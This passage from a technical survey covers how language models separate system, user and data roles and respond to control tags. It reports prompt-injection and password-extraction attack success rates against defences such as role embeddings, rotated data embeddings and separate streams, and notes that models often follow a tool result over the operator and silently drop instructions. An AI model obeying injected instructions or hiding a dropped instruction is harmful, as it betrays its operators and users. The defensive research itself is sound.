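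The role of splicing is also uncertain. In earlier runs at the smaller size, it increased steering at full strength by 12.2% with no loss of fluency, but models with and without it resisted the suffix search about equally well. Castillo and colleagues suspect that models this small follow instructions too poorly for such an attack to reveal a difference.

### Where the channel fails

Mancelle-3B lost most of its steering when the attacker could write directly into its layers. Each input token in this model supplies the usual embedding plus 14 more vectors, each of which enters the attention of a different layer. With the soft prompts in the table, the attacker could choose only the embedding, and the software derived the other vectors from it. When the attacker could choose all 15 vectors, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, not far above that of an unsteered reply. No real text can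 produce such vectors, so this attack requires control of the running model.

The researchers also subtracted a concept's direction from the hidden states while keeping at least 80% of the original fluency. This cut the concept score by up to 39% for Mancelle steered with sample replies, compared with 11% for Qwen steered by a prompt. A channel protects against hostile input but gives no special protection against someone who can change the model's computation.

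The model's own predictions may be a weak point for ordinary attackers as well. Text can't write to the channel, but by default the model fills the channel with predictions it makes after reading the text. An attacker might therefore choose words that lead it to predict the wrong signals. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they expect such an attack to require access to the model's internals. The main tests provide little evidence about it, because they ran Mancelle-3B at strength 6, where the developer's target replaces the predictions for the reply. A developer who wanted to set one property and leave the rest to the model would be less protected.

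Models with the channel also did worse on a combined benchmark of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Mancelle-3B scored 0.317 and the fine-tuned Pythia 0.338. The researchers attribute the difference to repeated data, since Mancelle went through its 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. That explanation fits the smaller models less well. Mancelle-400M scored 0.154, while the two ordinary decoders scored 0.221 and 0.213 with the same source data and number of training steps. Its multiple-choice results were no better than guessing, so the answer format may explain part of its low score.

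Labelling the data took 5–10% of the computing budget for Mancelle-3B, and that share is low only because training reused the same labelled text so often. With fresh text throughout, labelling would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. The larger dataset took up 2.7 terabytes after compression.

### Routes for the system prompt and for roles

Mancelle's channel specifies what kind of text to write but doesn't identify who wrote a given sentence, so a user's question and a stranger's web page would still reach the decoder as one stream of text. Other designs address this problem and can start from an existing model.

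*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) adds a separate route for the developer's instructions. It inserts new blocks after some layers of a finished model and trains only those blocks. In each block, every token can attend to the system prompt, and no other text competes for the attention weight. This prevents a long conversation from crowding out the system prompt, although the ordinary route also remains open.

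Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, label every token with its role. Their model learns one extra vector for each of four roles (system, user, data and output) and adds it to the embedding:

input vector = embedding of the token + vector of its role

The software chooses the role vector according to where the text came from. If a web page contains a perfect copy of the marker for a user's turn, every token of the copy still carries the data vector. Wu and colleagues prefer this to markers because only a few tokens in an ordinary prompt carry information about roles, so the signal may fade in a long document, and because an attacker who learns the markers can exploit them.

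They fine-tuned Llama models with and without the extra vectors. The vectors improved average resistance to instructions hidden in data by up to 15.75%, and to a wider range of attacks by up to 18.68%, but later tests were less favourable.

### Turning the data by 90 degrees

Those later tests come from Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, who rotate the embeddings of data instead of adding a vector to them. The software splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by a right angle:

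(x, y) → (−y, x)

Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at a right angle to the original. The same word therefore has clearly different representations as an instruction and as data. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to learn what it means.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that contained no attacks. They first measured separation with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, placing an unrelated command either with the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it obeys the command when it is with the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. Rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary models that had reserved markers and a written explanation of which part was data.

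The next table shows attack success rates on one of their tests, which uses the handwritten attacks from the StruQ experiments.

| Model | Markers and explanation | Added role vector | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.3% | 44.2% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.0% | 40.4% | 8.1% |
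| Mistral 7B | 33.4% | 50.4% | 9.6% |

Rotation lowered the average from 45.6% to 28.1%, while the added vector made almost no difference. But the benefit varied greatly between models and was negligible for two of the Llamas. Qwen3's figure of 47.0% is unreliable because its three runs differed widely. Rotation helped less when the user was attacking the system's instructions. It reduced attack success by about nine points on two such tests, by under three on a third and not at all on a fourth.

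A likely reason for the difference between the two methods is that the added vector's effect fades. With both, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, the classifier's accuracy with the added vector fell to about its level on an ordinary model, but with rotation it stayed higher.

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation itself caused the protection. In a model trained with it, they gave only the injected command the unrotated embeddings of an instruction, leaving its words and position unchanged. The model obeyed the command almost twice as often. This is cleaner causal evidence than the steering experiments on role tags provided, because the researchers changed only the signal that the software controls.

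Rotation alone is a much weaker defence than training on attacks, which let StruQ stop nearly all handwritten attacks of this kind. The two could be combined, since rotation changes the input and StruQ's training changes what the model learns from it. The published tests cover only single exchanges with two roles, while an agent needs to handle multiple exchanges and more than two roles.

### A separate stream for each role

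*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) goes further and replaces the single sequence with a table that has one column for each role in the conversation. At every step, the model reads one new token in each input column and writes one in each output column. The main purpose is to let the model think and answer while it is still reading. In one example, it interrupts a user who is describing how they mixed bleach with ammonia.

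Roles no longer need boundary markers, because the column identifies the speaker. The software adds a learned vector for the column to each token and counts positions separately in each column. Su and colleagues tested whether this helps against prompt injection by training two small Qwen models on ordinary tasks in separate streams, and two more on the same tasks in a single sequence. None of the models was trained on attacks.

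| Attack success rate | Qwen2.5-7B, one sequence | Qwen2.5-7B, streams | Qwen3-4B, one sequence | Qwen3-4B, streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| User against system, TensorTrust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| User against system, Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

The attack success rate fell by nearly half on hidden instructions but hardly at all on Gandalf, in which the attacker tries to extract a secret. A rate of 42% is still far too high for an agent that reads email from strangers.

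The streams are also not fully separate, because a token at step t can draw on every token before step t, in any column. If the system prompt and a user's message arrive together, the user's early words can influence how the model represents the later words of the system prompt. In an ordinary chat the system prompt comes first, so that can't happen. Mancelle's one-way connection prevents it too, and Su and colleagues suggest one-way links between streams as future work.

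Edelman and colleagues point out that the studies of role vectors, position gaps and separate streams report better resistance to prompt injection, but none of them tested forged special tokens. The closest test by Wu and colleagues was an attack from the StruQ experiments that fakes the end of a task. In all these designs, a forged marker would still carry the label of the untrusted source. But if the marker and the label never conflicted in training, the model has had no reason to learn to follow the label over the marker.

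## Does the order or position of tags matter?

When a developer sets three attribute tags at once, their order may change the output even if the developer didn't intend it to. Order can matter because the model receives each token's position, and each token draws only on the tokens before it. Without these two features, attention would give the same result in any order, because it computes a weighted sum. If *formal* comes before *French*, the vector for *French* includes some information from *formal*, but not vice versa. Swapping the tags reverses this, so the model generates the text from different vectors.

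Whether reordering the tags changes the output depends on how the model was trained. Five tags can be arranged in 120 orders, but a program that labels training text usually writes them in one fixed order, so the model is trained on only one of the 120.

If tags are clues, each one multiplies the odds by some factor, and the order of the factors doesn't change the product. A model that had learned perfectly from all 120 orders of five tags would therefore treat them alike, unless the order carried information. But training text that uses only one order contains no evidence about the other 119, so a model could fit that text perfectly and still do anything when the tags are rearranged.

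### Measuring the effect of order

A simple measure is the spread in success rate. Let s(π) be the share of outputs that have every requested property when the tags stand in order π. Then

spread = max s(π) − min s(π)

with the maximum and minimum taken over all orders of the same tags. The figures below are invented. Both models trained on the order in the first row.

| Order of tags | Model A | Model B |
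|---|---|---|
| French, formal, short | 96% | 84% |
| French, short, formal | 93% | 83% |
| formal, French, short | 90% | 84% |
| formal, short, French | 74% | 82% |
| short, French, formal | 88% | 83% |
| short, formal, French | 69% | 82% |
| Average | 85% | 83% |
| Spread | 27 points | 2 points |

Model A would score 12 points higher than Model B in a test that used only the trained order. Their averages are nearly equal, and a developer who can't control the order would be better off with Model B.

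The spread between the best and worst orders is never quite zero in practice, because of chance. If the true success rate is 85% in all six orders and each order is tested on its own set of 100 prompts, the expected spread is about 9 points. With 1,000 prompts per order, it falls to about 3. Comparing more orders raises it, to about 18 points for 120 orders with 100 prompts each. Using the same prompts for every order reduces the noise, since hard prompts then count equally against every order.

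### Few direct tests

Few studies seem to report what happens when several attribute tags are reordered. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested every order of two or three learned tokens and found that robustness to order improved with model size, up to 14 billion parameters.

In an older test, *Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It trained a separate set of vectors for each attribute of a restaurant review, such as a positive tone or Mexican food, and left the model itself unchanged. Placing two sets one after the other produced reviews with both attributes, although the sets had never been trained together. However, the model gave more weight to the second set, which was nearer the text. Each set had been trained alone at the front of the input, so the second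 set now had position numbers that it hadn't been trained with. It could also draw on the set before it.

Yang and colleagues removed both differences without further training. A mask stops the second set from attending to the first, and the software numbers each set's positions from 1, as in training. Swapping two sets of the same length then doesn't change what the model computes. If their lengths differ, the swap moves the starting position of the text. The writing was still less fluent than with a single attribute, because the two sets had never been trained together.

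Results from reordering ordinary instructions can't show how attribute tags would behave, because the words of an instruction appear in many positions throughout pretraining, whereas a reserved token may have appeared in only one.

### Where a translation model needs its tag

There is more evidence on position than on order. To test position, some researchers train a separate model for each one, which shows where a developer should put the tag when training a model. Others move the tag after training, which shows how much an existing model depends on the position used in training.

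The 2021 translation study by Wu and colleagues is of the first kind. Their models used an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. All the training pairs had English on one side, and the models were tested on translating between other languages, such as Dutch to Italian. The table gives BLEU scores for these pairs not seen in training, with the share of translations in the wrong language in brackets.

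| Before the source sentence | Before the translation | IWSLT17 | Europarl | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target tag | – | 16.0 (9.2%) | 32.3 (1.2%) | 10.7 (12.6%) |
| – | Target tag | 10.4 (29.5%) | 30.7 (1.1%) | 3.1 (58.5%) |
| Source tag, target tag | – | 2.0 (94.1%) | 8.0 (79.5%) | 4.1 (65.0%) |
| Source tag | Target tag | 7.7 (48.9%) | 29.8 (2.3%) | 1.9 (77.0%) |

On language pairs that were in the training data, the four placements differed by less than 0.3 BLEU on every dataset. A developer who tested only those pairs would have concluded that position didn't matter. The gap between the first two rows was also much smaller on Europarl, which had about ten times as much training text per language pair as the other two datasets.

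Wu and colleagues did not test the same two tags in reverse order, so the third row does not establish that order matters. More likely, the model neglected the target tag because every Dutch source sentence in training had an English translation, which made the source tag enough to predict the output language. Chai and colleagues found the same kind of neglect when the length of a headline could be partly predicted from its article.

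Later results fit this explanation. In *LCS*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a collection of 100 languages. With both tags before the source sentence, 82% of translations between untrained pairs came out in English. They also found why a tag directly before the translation does badly, by checking the language of each translation five words at a time. With the source tag on the source sentence and the target tag on the translation, the share in the correct language fell by about 20 points from beginning to end, and the share in English rose by about as much. The target tag's influence faded as the model produced more words after it, but stayed steady when the tag was placed before the source sentence.

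That placement also has a fault. When the training data contained many sentences in the wrong language, 39% of translations came out in the source language and only 44% in the right one. Sun and colleagues traced part of this to the encoder's early layers, where the tag apparently mixes with features of the source language. Hiding the tag from the first four layers reduced the share of translations in the source language to 13% but raised the share in English from 4% to 26%.

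Their own method avoids having to choose a position for the tag. It adds a vector for the target language to every token in the last two of the encoder's six layers, much as role vectors mark speakers. With this method, 85% of translations were in the right language with the noisy data and 87% with cleaned data. A target tag before the source sentence reached 82% with cleaned data, so most of the method's benefit came from making the model less sensitive to bad data.

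### Before or after a document

A tag that comes after a document can't guide the document's text, but it can still be useful in training, as Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond URLs* with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They left the tag's tokens out of the loss when it came first, as MeCo does, but included them when it came last, so the model had to predict the tag from the document.

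The table gives average scores over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, after training on 100 billion tokens. A model without labels scored 46.7.

| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

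In experiments by Fan and colleagues, a model needed 60 billion tokens to reach a score of 46.7 with the best labels placed before each document, and 80 billion with the best labels placed after it. The better position also depended on the label. A detailed quality score helped more before the document and a coarse one helped more after it, perhaps because predicting the exact score used too much of the model's capacity. These differences of 0.5 points are small, although they averaged three runs for every setting that beat the model without labels.

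None of the models received a label during these tests, so the scores show how much the labels helped the models learn but not which label position would steer them better.

Fan and colleagues also put two helpful labels, the web address and the detailed quality score, in front of the same document. The model learned faster at first but finished no better than one trained without labels. So the benefits of two tags that work separately may not add together, whatever their order.

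The researchers then found that much of the model's attention within the web address went to the opening "https://", which is the same for almost every page. Training with only those characters as the label brought no benefit (46.6). Language models often give their first few tokens a large share of attention regardless of content, an effect called an attention sink. A tag at the very front may therefore get attention because of its position rather than its meaning.

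### Nearness to the start as a shortcut

Role tags have a similar weakness. The system message comes first in almost every conversation, so a model could treat whatever comes first as the system's instructions and never learn to use the tag. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) on two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

They fine-tuned each model on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user's message could be read either as material for the task or as a request. If the task was to classify questions and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right answer was "Hypothetical". The examples contained no attacks, so the model couldn't do well by memorising what attacks look like. In the test, the model was in charge of a password, and users tried to talk their way past the model.

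Fine-tuning raised Llama's rate of correct responses to one type of attack from 10% to 90%. But when the researchers swapped the system's text with the user's, the model's answers hardly changed, because it had learned to follow certain kinds of task regardless of their tag. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected this and raised its scores on the two hardest types of attack from 33% each to 96% and 72%.

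The next test changed only the position of the main instruction within the system message. When the instruction came first, the model resisted every attack of one simple kind. It resisted fewer than half of them when the instruction followed a general opening remark of the kind many developers use, such as "You are an AI assistant". Placing the same remark after the instruction reduced resistance much less.

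The content of the inserted remarks might have affected the results, so Wang and colleagues ran two cleaner tests. In one, they inserted empty tokens such as line breaks. In the other, they left the text unchanged but raised the position numbers of the main instruction, as if it came later. In both tests, the model became less likely to follow the instruction as its position moved further from the start. The second test changed only the position numbers, so it is strong evidence that position partly determined which text these models treated as authoritative. The researchers suspect that attention sinks make the first tokens easy to recognise, whereas models get little exposure to role markers during pretraining.

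Their remedy, position-enhanced fine-tuning, leaves a gap in the numbering. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets

k + 1 + d

instead of k + 1, and the numbers run on from there. With d at 512, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that starts at 521. The order within each message stays the same. Every user token is now far from every system token, however the developer arranges the system message, and the software sets the gap, so no text can close it.

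On the original training data, the gap raised Llama's score on one of the hard attacks from 33% to 62%, but on the other only from 33% to 37%. Gemma's scores rose from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. Training the markers' own embeddings as well had almost no effect on the same attacks. Performance on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. The swapped examples helped Llama more than the gap did, but with both, the models resisted attacks better than with the examples alone, including when general remarks came first.

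Wang and colleagues also trained on prompts with remarks inserted at the front, which reduced the position effect. They consider this a patch, since a model may find another shortcut. The experiments cover one system message and one user message. A long conversation with tools would need more gaps, and nobody has shown that a model can distinguish them.

### Position, role and label in conflict

A system prompt differs from a user's message in its position, its role tag and often its wording. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates these factors by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reaches the model. In one of its 1,080 scenarios, the operator asks for field names in one capitalization style, while a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different one. Qwen3-8B used the style specified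 in the tool result.

The study covered 14 openly available models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Each was run with reasoning both off and on where possible, for a total of 26 configurations and about 1.9 million replies. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

Putting two conflicting instructions in separate messages can reverse which one a model follows. When both were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When each had its own message, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and in 16 of the 26 configurations they followed the later one more often. The position of the request also mattered. Qwen 3 followed the later instruction 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both instructions came before the request.

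The next table compares the families. The first column of figures covers instructions from the user, a tool or a saved note, tested in both orders. The second covers an operator's instruction that came first, in the system message (or the developer message for gpt-oss).

| Family | Later instruction wins | Operator's instruction wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
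| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its instruction hierarchy, so the trained-in view would predict this difference. But the model families also differ in chat format, and gpt-oss often took no action. With those replies counted, the operator's instruction prevailed in 51% of cases on the larger gpt-oss model and 35% on the smaller.

In an agent, tool results always arrive after the system message. On Qwen 3, this puts a stranger's web page returned by a tool in the stronger position.

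Laddha and colleagues then placed the operator's instruction first, either in the real system message or in a user message labelled as operator policy. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real system message did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. This drop may be due to the instruction's position rather than the role tag. All three chat formats put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the real version stood beside them and the labelled version came after them. The drop did not occur in any configuration for answer-format tasks, which had no such tools.

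Role tags do have some effect. When the operator's instruction came last, gpt-oss followed it 88% of the time in a real developer message and 54% to 63% of the time as labelled user text. Moving the operator's message to the end also helped on Qwen 3, by 20 to 48 points, but the model followed it more than half the time in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5's template doesn't allow a system message at the end.

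*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested models on 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as two different output languages. Every model met a requirement at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the system's requirement conflicted with the user's, models followed the system's between 10% and 96% of the time. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed the system's requirement less often than they would have if both requirements had been in one user message.

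An explicit rank might make position irrelevant. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a number from 1 to 6 and told the model to prioritize the lower number. The largest Qwen 3.5 model followed this rule 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. But some replies followed neither instruction, and if those count as failures, no model reached 95%, even with only two ranks. At most 3% of replies to a conflicting pair mentioned that an instruction had been dropped, so a user would seldom notice.

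These were mostly one-line instructions written for the test, and the figures are for openly available models. Companies that host models may add their own instructions and filters.

### Sorting, shuffling and removing the order

The easiest way to handle the order of attribute tags, without retraining the model, is to have the software that writes the tags sort them into the order used in training. If a developer may use any number of five tags in any order, there are 325 possible sequences, which sorting reduces to 31 combinations. A model always trained with all five tags may still do badly when only two are present, so training has to cover the smaller sets as well.

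A second remedy is to shuffle the tags in training so that their order no longer predicts anything. With a million examples, each of the 120 orders of five tags would appear about 8,300 times. Twelve tags have 479 million orders, so training would cover only a small fraction and the model would have to generalise to the rest. Shuffling should lower the spread but can't guarantee a spread of zero, and it doesn't seem to have been tested on attribute tags in any published comparison. The nearest evidence is the repair of SecAlign, where Chen and colleagues varied the position of stray instructions but also changed other parts of the training. Role tags allow less shuffling because the order of messages in a conversation shows who was answering whom.

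The third remedy is to give the model a set instead of a sequence. *LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2024) did this for 40 measurable properties of a text, such as its word count and number of difficult words.

1. Each requested value becomes a vector, to which the software adds a second vector that identifies the property.
2. A small network lets these vectors influence one another.
3. The software keeps only the largest value in each coordinate. From (3, 1) and (2, 5) it makes (3, 5), in either order.
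4. It adds the result to the embedding of the token that starts the text.

The properties are identified by name rather than position, so listing them in a different order should give exactly the same vector. Because this follows from the design, the spread across orderings would be zero without any training for it.

To cover smaller sets, the software hides a random share x of the properties in each training example, drawn from the density

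p(x) = b / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) · 1 / (1 + x)ᵇ⁺¹, for x between 0 and 1

With b set to 5, about 75% of draws hide less than 30% of the properties and about 10% hide more than half. The model therefore trains mostly on nearly complete sets of properties, with some sparse ones.

The next table shows the average squared error by number of requested properties. The researchers scaled each property to a variance of 1, so text unrelated to the request should score about 2. PTG is a rival method that puts a learned representation of the properties before the text.

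| Properties requested | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| PTG | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| LingGen | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

PTG was more accurate than LingGen with all 40 properties but had no useful effect with ten or fewer. LingGen worked about equally well regardless of the number of properties, which is the purpose of the random hiding. Its control was still loose, with an average error of 1.08, so it typically missed a target by about one standard deviation. The tests also used a model of only 350 million parameters and texts of at most 100 tokens.

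LingGen controls a fixed list of properties, and adding another requires a program that can measure it and a new round of training. An order-free design also cannot reconcile conflicting requests. When Elgaar and Amiri asked for a particular share of unique words, LingGen matched the requested word count less accurately, and reordering the two requests would not have helped.

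## What happens when a tag is reworded or a new one is added?

Rewording a tag can require new training, as adding a property to LingGen does. A model trained with a reserved token for "formal" was never trained on "businesslike" as a tag, so the reworded tag may in effect be a new one.

Renaming a tag requires no further training. The software can replace each accepted spelling with the trained tag before the model reads the input. It should do this only to the developer's own text, because attackers also use changed spellings. Alternatively, a developer can add a vocabulary entry and copy the old tag's embedding into it. The model computes with the embedding, so it will treat both entries identically. If the model has to write the tag as well as read it, the developer must also copy the numbers that produce the old tag's output score. Adding a tag for something that had no tag in training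 is harder.

### Empty tokens and borrowed meanings

A new tag can be an arbitrary token or a phrase in ordinary words. An arbitrary token gets all its meaning from training, but it has only one form, so nobody can phrase it badly.

A phrase in ordinary words already has a meaning from pretraining, which is why an invented web address could help a MeCo model. But the model also learned in pretraining how people normally use those words, and two phrases that mean the same to a person may affect it differently. Mancelle partly avoids this by accepting a one-sentence description, but it needs a network trained to translate descriptions into its own signals.

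A developer can also initialize a new token with the embeddings of ordinary words, as StruQ did with its markers. The token then has a fixed form and starts with the meaning of those words, which training can refine.

### The same requirement in different words

The most direct recent study of rewording tested instructions rather than tags, but a tag in ordinary words is a short instruction, so the results should carry over to some extent. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 100 short questions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They worded the length requirement in six ways and collected three replies to each version of each question. A program counted the words in the whole reply. The table leaves out two Gemini models, which the researchers analysed separately.

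| Wording, for a target of eight | Correct length | Average error, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% | 2.96 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% | 0.83 |
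| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% | 0.67 |

The best and worst wordings differ by 21 points. The researchers estimate with 95% confidence that the drop from the plain request to the worst wording is between 13 and 29 points. Negation alone can't explain the drop, because the double negative in the last row did as well as the plain request.

In a follow-up with nine of the models, the plain request scored 54.9% and a longer positive sentence scored 48.2%. The score fell to 36.7% for a positive sentence that ended with the number ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight"), close to the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. The researchers attribute the differences to a combination of length, scope, negation and the position of the number.

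A simpler pattern also fits the results. Of the twelve wordings tested, the four that contained the phrase "exactly eight words" (or the equivalent for another target) scored within 7 points of the plain request or above it. The other eight scored at least 8 points below it. The models may respond best to wording that was common in their training data, as the trained-in view would predict, but this is only a guess because the experiment didn't isolate that phrase.

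Wording also changed which model looked best. With "Use no word count except eight", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. About 24% of all pairs of models switched order. Readers could agree unanimously on what the instructions required even where the models' results differed widely.

Exact counting is difficult, and models failed about half the time even with the best wording, which left plenty of room for variation. GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning turned off. But wording affected other requirements too. An "avoid" wording also scored lowest when models had to use a keyword once or stay between 8 and 12 words. Wording also mattered for replies in JSON, a structured data format, but in a different direction.

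In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models. They wrote ten related prompts for each of 541 cases and counted a case as passed only if the model satisfied all ten. GPT-5, the most reliable model, satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only about 78% of the cases, a relative drop of 18.3%.

That drop is weaker evidence about wording than it seems. Some of the ten prompts are rewordings, but others change a number or add a harmless extra requirement. The score would also fall even if wording had no effect, because a model that passes each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, passes all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 scored higher than that, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in certain cases.

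The most effective remedy that Dong and colleagues found was to generate several replies and keep one that meets the requirement. With it, Qwen3-4B overtook the far larger Llama 3.3 70B. A developer can use it for length or format, which a program can check, but tone is harder to check.

### A change of one character

A tag in ordinary text also needs punctuation to set it apart, and the choice of punctuation can matter as much as the words. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few worked examples followed by a question. They changed only the character between the examples, trying 30 characters, including the line break. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. All the models date from 2024.

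| Model | Best character | Worst character | Average over all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 | 33.7 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 | 41.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 | 64.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 33.0 | 69.3 |

GPT-4o had the largest spread, at 46 points, but its average shows that its worst result, which came with a question mark, was an outlier. The spread also depended on the test, and was 2 to 10 points for the four open models on a science exam.

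Some of this variation may have little to do with what the models know. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five wrappers (the text around a question that sets the format of the answer) across four models and seven tasks, with 140,000 replies in total. Much of the difference in accuracy between wrappers arose because the scoring program couldn't read some of the answers. A developer might fix this by making the program accept more formats, without changing the prompt.

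*PromptPrism* (2025), by contrast, found no statistically significant difference between the separators it compared, although reordering the parts of the prompt did have an effect. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research in which more capable models were less sensitive to format but still affected by it. In the tests by Su and colleagues, larger models weren't consistently less sensitive. On a set of common-sense questions, the spread was 29 points for the smaller Llama and 40 for the larger.

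Naming the separator in the prompt helped more, raising Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7 to 63.9 and the larger Llama's average on the common-sense questions from 52.2 to 77.8. Fine-tuning a small Llama model with varied separators brought no improvement. The researchers suspect this was because the training conversations, unlike the test prompts, contained no worked examples. Varying a tag's form in training may likewise help only if the training text resembles the text in which people will use the tag.

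### Five ways to add a tag

The table lists the options from the most expensive to the cheapest.

| Method | Data needed | What changes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat pretraining | Labels for most of the training text | Every parameter | Performance when the tag is absent |
| Continue training | A large amount of newly labelled text | Every parameter | Skills that the new text doesn't exercise |
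| Fine-tune an adapter | Usually thousands of examples | Small added matrices | Style and subject, which drift towards the examples |
| Learn one embedding | Examples of the behaviour | One vector | Nothing while the token is absent |
| Describe it in words | None, apart from test prompts | Nothing | Nothing in the model, but results depend on phrasing |

Repeating pretraining gives the model the most practice with a tag, but the developer has to choose the tags beforehand. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, criticized CTRL for this, since it needed a full training run for a fixed list of about 50 tags. The labels can also be expensive, and MeCo's results show that a model trained only on tagged text does worse without a tag.

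Training a finished model further costs less than retraining it from scratch, but there is little direct evidence on how well this works for new tags. In the closest comparison, Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked less well when they were introduced late in training. Further training can also make a model lose earlier skills, so developers often mix in some of the original data.

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters beside a frozen model. The usual kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

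W + B·A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together have only 65,536. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

Fine-tuning of any kind can teach a model more than the developer intended. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned all the parameters of a GPT-2 model on film reviews tagged as positive or negative, then had it continue the openings of book chapters. Human raters thought 55% to 65% of the continuations resembled film reviews, compared with 3% for a larger GPT-2 without this training. The model had learned the subject of the examples along with their tone. An adapter could learn the same association from the same data.

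Learning one embedding avoids this risk for ordinary use. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only that word's embedding, so the model's output is guaranteed to stay the same when the new word is absent. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) extends the method by training on requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer", paired with answers that show the concept. For one word meaning "short", the example answers averaged 90 words, while the model's normal answers averaged 787.

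Describing the behaviour in words takes the least effort and is the easiest approach to revise. But a developer who relies on it should try several wordings, because one that works well may stop working after a small edit.

### Tokens that stand for an instruction

Radevski and colleagues combine the last two methods by training an embedding, which they call a steering token, to imitate a written instruction. The experiments cover 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in French, in lower case or in 10 to 50 words. Training a token has four steps.

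1. The researchers write ten paraphrases of the instruction.
2. A larger model answers 50,000 prompts, each with one of the paraphrases attached.
3. The model they want to steer reads each prompt twice, once with the instruction and once with the new token in its place. Both times it computes probabilities for every token of the larger model's answer.
4. Training adjusts the new token's embedding to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first.

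This is self-distillation, because the same frozen model acts as teacher (with the instruction) and student (with the token). If P is the teacher's distribution over the next token and Q is the student's, the loss is

L = T² · Σᵢ P(i) · log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The sum is zero when the two distributions match. T is the temperature, set to 10. The software divides all scores by T before converting them to probabilities. Two tokens with scores of 4 and 1 would normally have probabilities of 95% and 5%, but at this temperature they have 57% and 43%. The student therefore has to match the teacher on unlikely tokens as well as the most likely one.

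The paraphrase changes from one example to the next, so the token has to capture what all ten paraphrases have in common. Its embedding starts as the average of the instruction's word embeddings and keeps some of their meaning. After training, the nearest ordinary word to the token for French was "French".

To combine behaviours, the researchers trained one more token, which means "and". Its training used pairs of instructions as the teacher's input, and pairs of finished behaviour tokens with "and" between them as the student's. Only the embedding of "and" could change. It started at zero, and the loss included a penalty

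0.5 · Σ_b cos²(e_and, e_b)

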